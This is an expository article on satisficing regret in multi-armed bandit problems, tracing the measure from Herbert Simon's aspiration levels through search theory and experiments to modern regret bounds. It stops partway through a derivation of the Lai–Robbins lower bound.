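# Satisficing regret in sequential decisions: measuring the shortfall below a fixed threshold

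## What satisficing regret measures and how it differs from standard regret

Satisficing regret measures how far a learner's choices fall short of a fixed threshold when it chooses repeatedly among options of unknown quality. Each time the chosen option's average payoff is below the threshold, the shortfall is added to the total, and choices at or above the threshold add nothing. The word "satisficing" comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who used it for settling on an option that meets a set standard. Satisficing regret belongs to the theory of bandit problems, whose usual measure, standard regret, compares every choice with the best option available. The two measures are sometimes equal, but they can behave very differently over time. Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner (2023) proved in *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* that the expected total shortfall can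 stay below a constant however long the learner continues, provided some option beats the threshold.

### The bandit problem

Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) explain in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* that the name "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of these machines must decide which one to play with each coin. William Thompson, who studied the problem in 1933, was originally thinking of clinical trials, where a doctor must choose the next patient's treatment based on the results for earlier patients. Web companies now face the same problem when they choose which advertisement to show the next visitor, as does a radio that must find a usable channel.

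Formally, the learner chooses among $K$ options, called arms. Arm $i$ has a mean reward $\mu_i$, which the learner does not know. At each step $t = 1, 2, \dots, T$, where $T$ is the horizon, the learner picks one arm, $A_t$, and receives that arm's mean reward plus random noise. It observes nothing about the other arms at that step. The basic setting is stationary, so each arm's reward distribution stays the same over all $T$ steps.

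Noise makes this hard, because without it one try of each arm would reveal every mean. Suppose a good arm has mean 0.7, a poor arm has mean 0.5, and the noise is Gaussian with variance 1. The noise's standard deviation is then five times the difference between the means. A single reward from the poor arm is higher than one from the good arm about 44% of the time, and after a hundred tries of each, the poor arm still has the higher average in about 8% of cases. Such conditions are ordinary in this field. Michel and colleagues ran their main simulations with the same noise variance and twenty arms, and in one setting the means were evenly spaced from 0 to 0.95.

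So the learner must balance exploration, which means trying arms whose quality is still uncertain, with exploitation, which means using the arm that has done well so far. Any exploratory step may go to a poor arm, but a learner that stops exploring too soon may stay on a poor arm permanently. A regret measure quantifies the resulting loss.

### Two ways to score the same choices

Write $\mu^*$ for the mean of the best arm. Standard regret adds up, over all steps, how far the chosen arm's mean lies below it:

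$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\mu^* - \mu_{A_t}\right).$$

Satisficing regret puts a threshold $S$ in the place of $\mu^*$ and counts only shortfalls:

$$R_T^S = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\{S - \mu_{A_t},\, 0\}.$$

An arm with $\mu_i \ge S$ is a satisficing arm, and choosing it adds no satisficing regret, no matter how far $\mu_i$ exceeds the threshold. Michel and colleagues say there is "no benefit in overfulfilling" the threshold.

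Let $S = 0.6$ in the two-arm example, and suppose the learner makes six choices.

| Step | Arm | Mean reward | Loss against the best arm | Shortfall below 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | poor | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | good | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | poor | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 4 | good | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | good | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | good | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 3.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The order of the choices makes no difference to either total. All that counts is how often the learner took each arm. If $n_i(T)$ is the number of times it took arm $i$, then

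$$R_T = \sum_i (\mu^* - \mu_i)\, n_i(T), \qquad R_T^S = \sum_{i:\, \mu_i < S} (S - \mu_i)\, n_i(T).$$

The theory relies on this rewriting because, to bound satisficing regret, it is enough to bound how often the learner takes each arm that misses the threshold. The counts depend on noisy rewards, so they vary from run to run, and most theorems concern their expected values.

When there are two arms and the threshold lies between their means, satisficing regret is a fixed fraction of standard regret. In this example it is exactly half, since each choice of the worse arm adds 0.2 to standard regret and 0.1 to satisficing regret. The threshold of 0.6 is also the midpoint between the best and second-best means, which Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, call the optimal satisfaction level. Only the best arm meets that threshold, so finding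 a good-enough arm means finding the best one. If the total shortfall stays bounded in this example, standard regret does too. Bounded regret is possible here because the learner knows $S$ and knows that it lies between the two means.

Adding a third arm with mean 0.65 makes the two measures diverge. A learner that settles on this arm for 10,000 steps accumulates a standard regret of 500, because it loses 0.05 per step relative to the best arm. Its satisficing regret is zero because the arm meets the threshold, so it does not need to look for a better one.

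Satisficing regret and standard regret both use the mean of the chosen arm rather than the reward received. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call this mean-based version of standard regret "pseudo-regret". They prefer it because chance alone moves a sum of $T$ rewards by an amount of order $\sqrt{T}$. In general, no algorithm can be expected to keep its regret below that order when compared with the arm that happened to earn the most, but good algorithms hold pseudo-regret to a multiple of $\log T$.

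The choice matters even more for satisficing. Suppose the score added up $\max\{0.6 - r_t, 0\}$, where $r_t$ is the reward received at step $t$. A learner that never left the good arm would still receive a reward below 0.6 on 46% of its steps, and its score would rise by about 0.35 per step on average. No algorithm could stop that total from growing in proportion to $T$. Hajiabolhassan and Ortner, in *Online Regret Bounds for Satisficing in MDPs*, similarly warn that for decisions with changing states, regret computed from the random rewards themselves cannot stay constant, because of the same $\sqrt{T}$ fluctuations.

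Whether the mean is the right measure depends on the application. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard, 2015) gives the example of an animal that must eat a certain amount each day and makes many small foraging decisions. Good and bad luck largely cancel by evening, so the mean is the right measure. If every meal had to be big enough, the animal would face a different problem, for which the paper defines a separate objective.

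The learner cannot compute either regret total while it is playing, so both are tools for someone analysing the algorithm from outside. Standard regret depends on the best mean, which the learner does not know, so only an omniscient observer could compute it, as Reverdy and colleagues point out. For satisficing regret, the learner knows the threshold $S$ but still does not know the true mean of the arm it has chosen.

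### Attainable thresholds and the two gaps

A threshold is attainable if at least one arm meets it ($S \le \mu^*$). The papers call this the realizable case, but they differ slightly in how they treat the boundary, $S = \mu^*$. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (Feng, Ma and Zhu, 2024) includes it. The main theorems of Michel and colleagues require an arm strictly above the threshold, as does the assumption in *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* (Zhang, Zhu and Xie, 2026).

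Two distances describe how hard an attainable problem is. The satisficing gap of an arm that misses the threshold is $S - \mu_i$, and for the problem as a whole it is the smallest of these:

$$\Delta_S = \min\{S - \mu_i : \mu_i < S\}.$$

The exceeding gap runs the other way, from the threshold up to the best arm:

$$\Delta_S^* = \mu^* - S.$$

In the two-arm example, both equal 0.1, which simplifies the arithmetic but hides that they represent different problems.

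A small satisficing gap means that some bad arm looks almost acceptable. The average of $n$ rewards with variance 1 has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so to see that an arm lies 0.1 below the threshold the learner needs something like 100 observations, at a cost of 0.1 each: about 10 in all. Now add an arm with mean 0.59. Each choice of it costs only 0.01, but the learner needs something like 10,000 observations to be sure that it fails, and the bill comes to about 100. Near misses are cheap per step and expensive in total. (This is a rough count and leaves constants out; it also assumes that the learner insists on unmasking the arm, and it may not have to.)

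A small exceeding gap creates the opposite risk, that a good arm looks bad. When the good arm's mean is 0.7, its average after 100 tries still falls below 0.6 about 16% of the time, and a learner that relied on that average would go back to exploring. If the mean were 0.61, the average would fall below 0.6 about 46% of the time.

### How the two totals are related

When $S$ is attainable, a comparison of single steps is enough. Suppose the chosen arm meets the threshold. Its satisficing loss is zero, and its standard loss is somewhere between zero and $\mu^* - S$. Suppose instead that the arm misses. Then the losses are $S - \mu_i$ and $\mu^* - \mu_i$, and the second is larger by exactly $\mu^* - S$. Adding over all steps gives

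$$R_T^S \;\le\; R_T \;\le\; R_T^S + T(\mu^* - S).$$

By the left-hand inequality, satisficing regret never exceeds standard regret, so any upper bound on an algorithm's standard regret also bounds its satisficing regret. Feng, Ma and Zhu (2026), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks*, point this out because it fails in their own setting, where the learner has a limited budget. The inequality requires that no single choice ever beat the benchmark, and with a budget some choices can. The right-hand inequality limits how far standard regret can exceed satisficing regret. Satisficing regret can stay constant while standard regret grows by up to $\mu^* - S$ at every step, as it does for the learner that settles on the 0.65 arm.

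When the threshold $S$ equals the best arm's mean $\mu^*$, satisficing regret equals standard regret, as Reverdy and colleagues observe. When $S$ is no higher than the worst arm's mean, every arm is good enough, so satisficing regret is zero whatever the learner does.

If $S$ lies above $\mu^*$, every arm misses. The shortfall of any arm then splits into a part that no one could have avoided and a part that comes from not choosing the best arm, $S - \mu_i = (S - \mu^*) + (\mu^* - \mu_i)$, so

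$$R_T^S = R_T + T(S - \mu^*).$$

If the threshold in the example is raised to 0.8, the two poor choices each fall short by 0.3 and the four good ones by 0.1. The satisficing regret is then 1.0, which equals the standard regret of 0.4 plus 0.1 for each of the six choices. Even if a learner knew all the means, its satisficing regret would grow linearly with the number of choices.

This is why Michel and colleagues switch to standard regret for guarantees about unattainable thresholds. Shinriki and colleagues report standard regret in their simulations partly for the same reason. They argue that when the threshold is too high, comparing methods by satisficing regret amounts to comparing slopes. They also wanted one scale for satisficing methods and for Thompson sampling, a leading method for finding the best arm. When the threshold is unattainable, the term $T(S - \mu^*)$ in the identity is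 the same for every method, so any two methods differ in satisficing regret by exactly as much as they differ in standard regret.

### A surplus does not pay for a shortfall

The six choices in the table have an average mean reward of 3.8/6, or about 0.63, which is above the target of 0.6. The learner's satisficing regret is still 0.2, because the $\max$ in the formula applies to each step separately, so a surplus at one step does not offset a shortfall at another. Without the $\max$, the same choices would score $6 \times 0.6 - 3.8 = -0.2$, a surplus.

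The difference becomes large over long horizons. Over 10,000 steps, a learner that alternates between the two arms averages 0.6, exactly the threshold, but incurs a satisficing regret of 500. A learner that takes the poor arm at every tenth step averages 0.68, which is above the threshold, and still incurs a satisficing regret of 100.

A perfect long-run average does not keep satisficing regret bounded either. Feng and colleagues note that an ordinary bandit algorithm eventually converges on the best arm and reaches a satisfactory total reward, but the number of times it has chosen arms below the threshold keeps rising with the horizon. Suppose a learner takes the poor arm $50 \ln T$ times in $T$ steps. At $T = 10{,}000$, that is about 460 times, for an average reward of 0.691 and a satisficing regret of 46. At a million steps, the average is nearly perfect at 0.6999, but the satisficing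 regret has risen to 69 and will keep growing slowly without limit.

Satisficing regret doesn't let rewards above the threshold make up for shortfalls below it, which clearly makes sense in some applications. Feng and colleagues describe an operator who tunes a cloud service so that, for example, 99% of requests finish within a time limit. An excellent configuration this week doesn't help the users who had a bad one last week. The same applies to their example of a retailer who aims to keep products in stock 90–95% of the time, since customers who find an empty shelf may not return. But if the rewards are money paid into one account, what matters is the total, and satisficing regret penalizes the learner for dips that nobody would notice.

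Some models let earlier gains offset later losses. In *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016), the learner has a default arm and must keep its total reward from falling too far below what the default would have earned. Each choice of the default increases how much reward the learner can risk on later exploration. Satisficing regret allows no such offset, so every choice of an arm below the threshold counts in full, regardless of earlier choices.

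For the same reason, satisficing regret can never be negative, as Zhang and colleagues stress. They contrast it with another kind of regret in the literature, which is measured against a reference sequence of good-enough actions and becomes negative whenever the learner does better than the reference.

### Where the average is taken

There is one wrinkle in the definition that can trip up a careful reader. Michel and colleagues do not quite print the formula given above. Theirs has an expectation inside the $\max$:

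$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\{S - \mathbb{E}[\mu_{A_t}],\, 0\}.$$

Zhang and colleagues take the positive part first and average afterwards:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\{S - \mu_{A_t},\, 0\}\right].$$

Feng and colleagues define the sum for a single run and then bound its expectation, which is equivalent. *Lenient Regret for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Merlis and Mannor, 2020) introduces a related measure that also has the outer expectation but ignores any shortfall from the best arm smaller than a tolerance $\varepsilon$.

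The order matters because $\max\{S - x, 0\}$ is a convex function of $x$, sloping down to zero at $x = S$ and staying flat after that. By Jensen's inequality, a convex function of an average is never larger than the average of the function. So at every step, the version with the expectation inside the maximum is never larger than the version with the expectation outside.

The inner version can be much smaller than the outer one. In the two-arm example, let $p$ be the probability that the learner takes the poor arm at a given step. The expected mean reward is then $0.7 - 0.2p$, and the regret for that step is $\max\{0.2p - 0.1,\, 0\}$ under the inner version and $0.1p$ under the outer version. A learner that picks an arm by flipping a fair coin at every step has $p = 1/2$, so its regret per step is 0 under the inner version and 0.05 under the outer one. After 10,000 steps, the totals are 0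 and 500.

Worse, the expectation averages over all randomness, including that of earlier steps. A learner could flip one coin at the start and stay with the resulting arm forever. Half of all such learners would take the poor arm 10,000 times in a row, and the inner version would still be zero. Taken literally, the inner version would also make constant regret almost trivial to achieve. If a learner's probability $p$ of taking the poor arm shrinks towards zero, $p$ eventually stays below one half. From then on the inner version adds nothing, even if the learner never stops returning to the poor arm.

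Almost certainly nobody meant this, and the theorem does not depend on it. The proof in Michel and colleagues starts by writing satisficing regret as

$$\sum_{i:\, \mu_i < S} (S - \mu_i)\, \mathbb{E}[n_i(T)],$$

which is the outer version: the expected number of times the learner takes each bad arm, multiplied by that arm's shortfall. A bound on the larger quantity is automatically a bound on the smaller one, so the result holds on either reading. Their remark that standard algorithms pile up satisficing regret of order $\log T$ rests on the same way of counting. And in Michel (2024), in *Algorithms for Satisficing in Reinforcement Learning*, an internship report with the same basic algorithm, theorem and proof, the formula has no expectation inside the $\max$ at all. The simplest explanation is a slip of notation.

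In the budgeted setting, averaging inside the $\max$ can be deliberate. Feng and colleagues let the learner choose a policy at each step, meaning a probability distribution over arms, and compare the policy's mean reward with the threshold. A policy that picks the 0.7 arm or the 0.5 arm with equal probability therefore counts as satisficing at $S = 0.6$. They allow this because, when resources are limited, a mixture of arms may be the only way to reach the threshold without running out. They also take an expectation outside the $\max$, over the policies the learner ends up choosing, which prevents the worst misuse of averaging. A learner that flips a coin once at the start and then sticks with the 0.5 arm still incurs regret at every step.

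## Satisficing and aspiration levels in decision theory, 1947–2011

Simon came to the idea of a good-enough threshold through a study he did in 1934–35 of how Milwaukee's school board and public works department jointly ran the city's recreation facilities. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on the programme's purpose, yet they argued constantly over how to split the money between maintaining the grounds and supervising play. Simon (1978) explained in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, that the managers could not follow the textbook rule of shifting money between the two uses until the last dollar did equal good in both, because nobody could measure how much good a dollar did in either.

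Simon drew the central theme of *Administrative Behavior* (1947) from such cases. People do not know all their options, cannot foresee every event that matters and cannot work out all the consequences, so their rationality is "bounded". Simon later admitted that the book mostly listed ways people fall short of omniscience. It did not explain how people with these limits manage to choose, which he took up in two papers, from 1955 and 1956.

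### A payoff with two values

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) began by noting that the standard theory requires a rational agent to know which outcomes each action could lead to, rank all those outcomes on one scale and, in most versions, attach a probability to each. He saw no evidence that people do this, or could, when a choice is at all complicated.

His main simplification was to let the payoff take only two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. Someone selling a house might regard any price of $15,000 or more as satisfactory and anything less as unsatisfactory. Psychologists already called such a boundary the aspiration level.

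Simon himself raised the objection that a seller who finds both $16,000 and $25,000 satisfactory would still rather have $25,000. He answered that the seller may never face that choice, because offers often come one at a time and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. He added that if extra money matters less and less to the seller, a payoff with a single step may approximate the true one fairly well.

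With this payoff, choosing becomes a search for any action that is sure to turn out well enough. Write $G$ for the set of satisfactory outcomes and $O_a$ for the outcomes that might follow action $a$. The agent looks for an action with

$$O_a \subseteq G,$$

so every outcome that might follow has to be satisfactory. Once the agent has found such an action, more information cannot improve the choice, because no payoff is higher than 1.

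Simon tried the method on two middle-game chess positions. Eight further moves by each player allow about $10^{24}$ legal continuations. He needed to examine fewer than 100 of them because he was looking for a move that led to a clearly won position whatever the opponent replied. He also extended the rule to goals with no common measure. Someone comparing jobs can set one minimum for salary and another for climate, and accept a job that meets both, without deciding how many dollars a mild winter is worth.

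Several actions may pass the test, or none may. When several would pass, Simon's agent takes the first of these it examines. In the house example, the buyers determine the order of the offers, so the rule predicts which offer the seller accepts. A chess player likewise plays the first forced mate they see, but Simon had no theory of which mate that would be, so the rule does not predict the player's choice when there are several.

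The aspiration level falls when satisfactory options are hard to find, until one qualifies, and rises when they are easy to find, so that fewer qualify. An agent that finds no satisfactory option can also keep its standard and look for new options, and Simon thought that more persistent agents would rely more on this. He called the rule for adjusting the aspiration level "a vague principle" and gave no formula for it.

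Simon first used the word "satisfice" a year later, in *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956). He described an organism with very limited abilities that still finds enough food because its simple rule suits its environment. He wrote, "Evidently, organisms adapt well enough to 'satisfice'; they do not, in general, 'optimize'."

### Is satisficing only optimization with search costs?

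Economists replied that a perfectly rational agent would also stop before seeing every option, because search takes time and money. On this view, the aspiration level is the point at which further search is no longer worthwhile, and a satisficer is an optimizer who takes the time and money spent on search into account.

Simon had worked out the mathematics behind this objection himself, in the appendix to the 1955 paper. (His Nobel lecture misplaces it in the 1956 one.) A seller sets an acceptance price $d_k$ for each day $k$ and must sell by day $n$. Let $p_k(y)$ be the probability density of the day's highest offer $y$. The chance of selling on day $k$, if the house is still unsold, is $P_k = \int_{d_k}^{\infty} p_k(y)\,dy$, and that day contributes $e_k = \int_{d_k}^{\infty} y\,p_k(y)\,dy$ to the expected sale price. Raising $d_i$ slightly changes the outcome only when an offer lands right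 at $d_i$. The seller then gives up $d_i$ and gets whatever waiting brings, so at the best acceptance price the two must be equal:

$$d_i = \sum_{k=i+1}^{n} e_k \prod_{j=i+1}^{k-1} (1 - P_j).$$

The right-hand side is the expected sale price if the house is still unsold after day $i$ and the seller acts optimally from then on.

Suppose a seller must sell a house by day 5 and receives one offer a day, equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000. On day 5 the seller must accept any offer, which will average $15,000, so on day 4 anything above $15,000 is worth accepting. Half of the day-4 offers are above that price, and those average $17,500. At the start of day 4 the seller therefore expects to get $16,250, halfway between $17,500 and $15,000, and this becomes the acceptance price for day 3. The same calculation gives $16,953 for day 2 and $17,417 for day 1.

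If there is no deadline but each new offer costs $c$ to obtain, the optimal threshold is a constant $r$, which economists call the reservation price. It solves

$$\int_r^{\infty} (y - r)\, p(y)\, dy = c.$$

The left side is the expected gain from one more offer for a seller who already has $r$ in hand. With the same range of offers, a cost of $50 gives a reservation price of $19,000, and a cost of $200 gives $18,000. A seller who holds out for $18,000 from habit therefore makes the same choices as one who has calculated that each further offer costs $200. Any fixed threshold inside the range is optimal for some search cost.

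Thresholds are common in the theory of optimal stopping. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), a survey of the field, gives the example of the secretary problem, in which an employer sees candidates in random order, must accept or reject each on the spot, and wants the best one. The optimal rule is to reject roughly the first 37% and then hire the first candidate who is better than all of those. In George Stigler's influential 1961 theory of search, a buyer, for example of a used car, likewise weighs the cost of more searching against its return. Simon complained that Stigler had poured search theory "back into the old bottle of classical utility maximization".

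Simon answered this objection by arguing that the seller needs nearly complete information about future offers to calculate the optimal acceptance price, but none to use a price once it is set. If the seller in the five-day example wrongly believes that offers range from $12,000 to $22,000, the same calculation gives $19,417 for the first day. Only about 6% of offers exceed that price, compared with 26% for the correct one. Search costs are no easier to know, and Simon said the central argument of his paper was that an organism generally does not know them. He thought a seller without this information "will be satisfied with a more bumbling kind of rationality", starting with a high price, watching the offers that come in, and adjusting the price until an acceptable offer turns up.

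The economists showed that a well-chosen threshold is as good as optimization, whereas Simon asked where a good threshold would come from. An agent can derive one from optimal stopping theory only if it already knows the distribution of offers. But Simon's reply doesn't guarantee that the bumbling seller gets a good price. He accepted that comparing two procedures requires a broader standard that covers both. In his Nobel lecture, he even allowed that an aspiration level that adapts to experience might, in the long run, lead to the same choices as optimization that includes search costs.

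Artinger and colleagues resolve the dispute by distinguishing two kinds of problem. When the options, outcomes and probabilities are known, optimization is the standard, and satisficing can fall short of it. When nobody can list the possible outcomes, or no computer could find the best option, the optimum can't be calculated, and simple threshold rules sometimes outperform complex ones. Their examples include online used-car dealers, who behave much like Simon's seller. Virtually all of them start with a high price and cut it at fixed intervals until the car sells. Two nearly identical cars at one dealership can therefore have different prices, because one has been for sale longer and its price has already been cut.

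### An aspiration level that finds the best arm

Simon only suggested that adaptive aspirations might lead to optimal choices. In *Case-Based Optimization*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996) proved that adaptive aspirations can do so in a bandit problem with a finite number of arms and no separate cost of search.

Their agent has no beliefs about the arms and makes no plans. It remembers what each arm has paid and judges those payments against its current aspiration level $H_t$. The score of arm $i$ at step $t$ is

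$$U_i(t) = \sum_{j<t:\, A_j = i} (x_j - H_t),$$

where $x_j$ is the reward it received at step $j$. An arm it has never tried scores zero. The agent always takes the arm with the highest score, so it stays with a satisfying arm and turns to a new one only when every arm it has tried has a negative score. After each step the aspiration level moves part of the way towards the best average so far, $\bar X_t$:

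$$H_t = \alpha H_{t-1} + (1 - \alpha)\, \bar X_t, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1.$$

Gilboa and Schmeidler call this kind of adjustment "realistic", but on its own it can fail badly. Suppose two arms always pay 0.7 and 0.5, and the initial aspiration level is 0.4. If the agent tries the 0.5 arm first, that arm gets a positive score while the other stays at zero. The aspiration level then climbs towards 0.5 but never passes it, so the agent keeps choosing the same arm and never learns that the other is better.

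Starting with a high aspiration level avoids this problem. At an aspiration level of 1, the two arms fall short by 0.3 and 0.5 per use. Each use makes an arm's score more negative, so the agent keeps switching to the arm with the smaller total shortfall, and it uses the 0.7 arm about 62% of the time. Meanwhile, the aspiration level falls towards 0.7. When it reaches 0.71, the better arm falls short by only 0.01 per use and the worse one by 0.21, so keeping their totals about equal means using the better arm about 95% of the time. That share approaches 100% as the aspiration level approaches 0.7.

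When rewards are noisy, a high starting aspiration level works only with high probability. Gilboa and Schmeidler's first theorem shows that, for any set of arms and any $\varepsilon > 0$, a high enough starting level makes the fraction of steps on which the agent takes a best arm tend to 1 with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$. The necessary level depends on the arms, which the agent does not know, and no single level is high enough for every problem.

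Gilboa and Schmeidler's second theorem removes that dependence. At certain steps the agent sets its aspiration to $\bar X_t + h$, a fixed amount $h > 0$ above the best average so far. There must be infinitely many of these steps, but their share of all steps must tend to zero. The fraction of best-arm choices then tends to 1 with probability 1, for any arms and any starting level.

In the model, the agent chooses by total score but updates its aspiration level by averages. Gilboa and Schmeidler defend this mixture with the example of a diner who recommends a restaurant as the best in town but, having eaten there yesterday, goes elsewhere tonight. The mixture also has a practical purpose, because an agent that chose by averages alone might never return to an arm that had bad luck in its first few tries. A high aspiration level that never came down would be no better, since the agent would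 find all the arms about equally bad and use them about equally often.

This result partly supports Simon's guess, but it describes only the very long run and gives no rate. The ambitious steps that let the agent find the best arm also guarantee that it never stops making bad choices. At such a step, an arm that the agent has used $n$ times has a score of at most $-hn$. If the agent leaves an arm alone while it keeps using the others, that arm will eventually have the highest score, and the agent will take it again. So if any arm lies below a fixed threshold $S$, the total shortfall below $S$ grows without limit.

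### Do people stop at a reservation level?

It is hard to tell from final choices alone whether people satisfice. Someone who picks an inferior option may have stopped at a threshold before seeing the better one, or may have seen it and misjudged it. Without knowing the order of search, an observer can explain almost any choice with some threshold.

Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, avoided this problem by recording how people's choices changed during the search. The options were amounts of money, each written in words as a series of additions and subtractions, so working out an option's value took effort. Each list had 10, 20 or 40 options, and each calculation had three or seven operations. Most amounts were small, averaging about $4, but a few were much higher, up to a limit of $35.

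In an ordinary version of the task, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit. They missed the best option 38% of the time and earned an average of $3.12 less per round than the best option would have paid. In the main experiment, 76 students worked through 1,066 lists and could change their selection at any time. The computer picked a random moment within two minutes and counted only the option selected at that moment, so students had an incentive to always keep the best option they had found selected. Each change therefore showed what the student had found and whether it was good enough to stop searching.

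Students mostly moved from worse options to better ones, as people do if they evaluate options one by one and keep the best. For 68 of the 76, this pattern was clearly stronger than random switching would produce. Caplin and colleagues used data from these 68 to estimate the value at which search stopped in each version of the task. They assumed that everyone facing the same kind of list shared one stopping value, with some random variation around it.

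| Options in the list | Operations per option | Best option missed | Estimated stopping level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 11% | $9.54 |
| 10 | 7 | 47% | $6.36 |
| 20 | 3 | 26% | $11.18 |
| 20 | 7 | 59% | $9.95 |
| 40 | 3 | 38% | $15.54 |
| 40 | 7 | 81% | $10.84 |

A rule of stopping at these levels and continuing below them matched 82–90% of decisions for the short calculations and 78–81% for the long ones, compared with 50% for coin-flipping. Two rival explanations did worse. People who found something good at once stopped early, whereas they would have kept looking if they searched for a fixed time and then took the best option they had found. People also missed the best option in 81% of the hardest lists. If they had evaluated every option but made arithmetic mistakes, mistakes big enough to fit their choices would have led them to miss it in 44%.

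People do seem to use thresholds, but these only partly match the ones an optimizer would use. Caplin and colleagues derived the optimal rule for their task, a version of the reservation-price equation above. Students settled for less when longer calculations made each option harder to evaluate, as the rule predicts. But the optimal threshold does not depend on how many options the list holds, and the students' threshold rose steeply with that number. Putting the estimates for short calculations into the equation, with utility measured in dollars, gives an implied cost of about 36 cents for evaluating an option in a list of 10 and about 8 cents in a list of 40, even though the calculations were equally hard in both.

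In the main experiment, an optimizer also had a reason to lower its threshold as a round went on, because the random moment was increasingly likely to have passed. The students showed no sign of becoming less choosy. Their choices conflicted with a falling threshold in 32% of the relevant comparisons and with a fixed one in 24%.

The students had even seen a graph of the distribution of amounts, the information that Simon said a seller lacks. At least for these students, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that satisficing is really a form of optimization. Caplin and colleagues suggest that people carry over a rule of thumb from everyday life, where looking further through a large selection also teaches them what is available.

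Other evidence is more mixed. In an eye-tracking study of choices under time pressure, Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) found a stopping rule that combined features of optimal search and satisficing. In *Complexity and Satisficing*, Salant and Spenkuch (2022) studied chess, Simon's own example. Using hundreds of millions of moves by experienced players, they confirmed predictions that follow from a satisficing model and conflict with maximization.

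### What satisficing regret keeps from Simon and what it changes

Satisficing regret is the total shortfall of the chosen arms' means below $S$. Like Simon's payoff function, it has a threshold and treats everything above it as equally good. But Simon's payoff is zero for every unsatisfactory offer, so $14,900 is as bad as $5,000, whereas satisficing regret increases with the distance below the threshold.

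The consequences of examining an option also differ. Simon's seller can turn down ten low offers and lose only time, because looking at an offer does not mean accepting it. A bandit learner can find out about an arm only by taking it, and incurs the shortfall each time the arm is below $S$. However, satisficing regret does not count effort. A learner that tried a thousand different arms, all above $S$, would have no satisficing regret, while the students in the experiment had to work through a sum for every option they examined. Because the measure includes no search costs to optimize, the old dispute over them does not apply to it.

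Simon's aspiration level falls when the agent finds nothing acceptable, so some option eventually qualifies. In satisficing regret, the threshold $S$ is fixed, and if no arm reaches it, the regret keeps growing however well the learner chooses. But a fixed $S$ can be used to judge any algorithm, including one that never compares anything with a threshold, whereas Simon was describing a procedure that people might follow.

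The largest change comes from noise. Simon's seller knows what an offer is worth on seeing it, and under his general rule an action is satisfactory only if all its possible outcomes are. No arm with Gaussian rewards could meet that condition, because even an excellent arm sometimes gives a low reward. Under satisficing regret, an arm needs only a mean of at least $S$, but one reward is poor evidence about a mean.

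Suppose a learner applies Simon's stopping rule directly to the earlier two-arm example, with means of 0.7 and 0.5, noise of variance 1 and $S = 0.6$. It picks its first arm at random, switches after every reward of 0.6 or less, and stays permanently with the first arm that gives a reward above 0.6. The poor arm does so on 46% of tries and the good arm on 54%, so the learner settles on the poor arm about 45% of the time and then incurs an expected regret of 0.1 at every step. Its expected satisficing regret therefore grows in proportion to the horizon. To avoid this, a learner must be able to leave an arm that earlier looked good enough.

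## Why regret against the best arm keeps growing, and how a known reference value stops it, 1985–2019

A learner that wants the best arm must leave arms that turn out worse than they first seemed, and must also return to arms that look bad, in case the bad impression came from bad luck. Faure, Gaillard and colleagues (2015), in *Online Learning and Game Theory*, give an example of a learner that fails to return. One arm gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the other always gives 1/4. The learner tries each arm once and from then on takes the one with the higher average. Half the time the first arm gives 0 on its only try, so the learner never takes it again, and its expected reward is 1/4 lower at every later step than if it had taken that arm. The expected standard regret therefore grows by at least 1/8 per step.

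The statistician Herbert Robbins had earlier proposed a rule for two arms that reserves certain steps for each arm in advance, at increasingly wide intervals, and plays the arm with the higher average reward on all other steps. The average reward then approaches the best mean, but the right spacing of the reserved steps depends on properties of the arms that the learner does not know. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, showed that a good learner must return to each inferior arm at least a number of times proportional to $\log T$, so standard regret never stops growing.

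### The world in which the poor arm is best

Lai and Robbins require only that, on every problem, the learner's expected regret grow more slowly than every power $T^a$ with $a > 0$. This excludes a learner that always takes arm 1, which has no regret if arm 1 is the best but has regret proportional to $T$ if another arm is better.

In the earlier two-arm example, the arms have means of 0.7 and 0.5 and Gaussian noise of variance 1. Suppose there is a second world in which the 0.7 arm is the same, but the other arm has a mean slightly above 0.7. The learner has no information at the start about which world it is in. In the second world it has to take the other arm on almost every step, so a run in which it took that arm only a few hundred times would have regret proportional to $T$. To keep its regret low there, the learner must limit the probability of such runs to roughly $1/T$.

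The two worlds differ only in the rewards of that one arm, so the learner can tell them apart only by trying it. If the mean reward of arm $i$ is $\Delta_i = \mu^* - \mu_i$ below that of the best arm, and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, each reward from the poor arm adds on average $\Delta_i^2/(2\sigma^2)$ to the log odds in favour of the true world. In the example this is 0.02, so after $N$ tries of that arm the learner's data are about $e^{0.02N}$ times as probable in the true world as in the other one.

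This limits how far the learner's behaviour can differ between the worlds. If a run with $N$ tries of the poor arm has a probability of $1/T$ in the second world, its probability in the true world is at most about $e^{0.02N}/T$. For $N = 40 \ln T$ that comes to $T^{-0.2}$, which shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. So the learner almost never gets by with $40 \ln T$ tries of the poor arm, and the same argument works for any multiple below 50. For Gaussian rewards in general, the result is

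$$\liminf_{T\to\infty} \frac{\mathbb{E}[n_i(T)]}{\ln T} \;\ge\; \frac{2\sigma^2}{(\mu^* - \mu_i)^2}.$$

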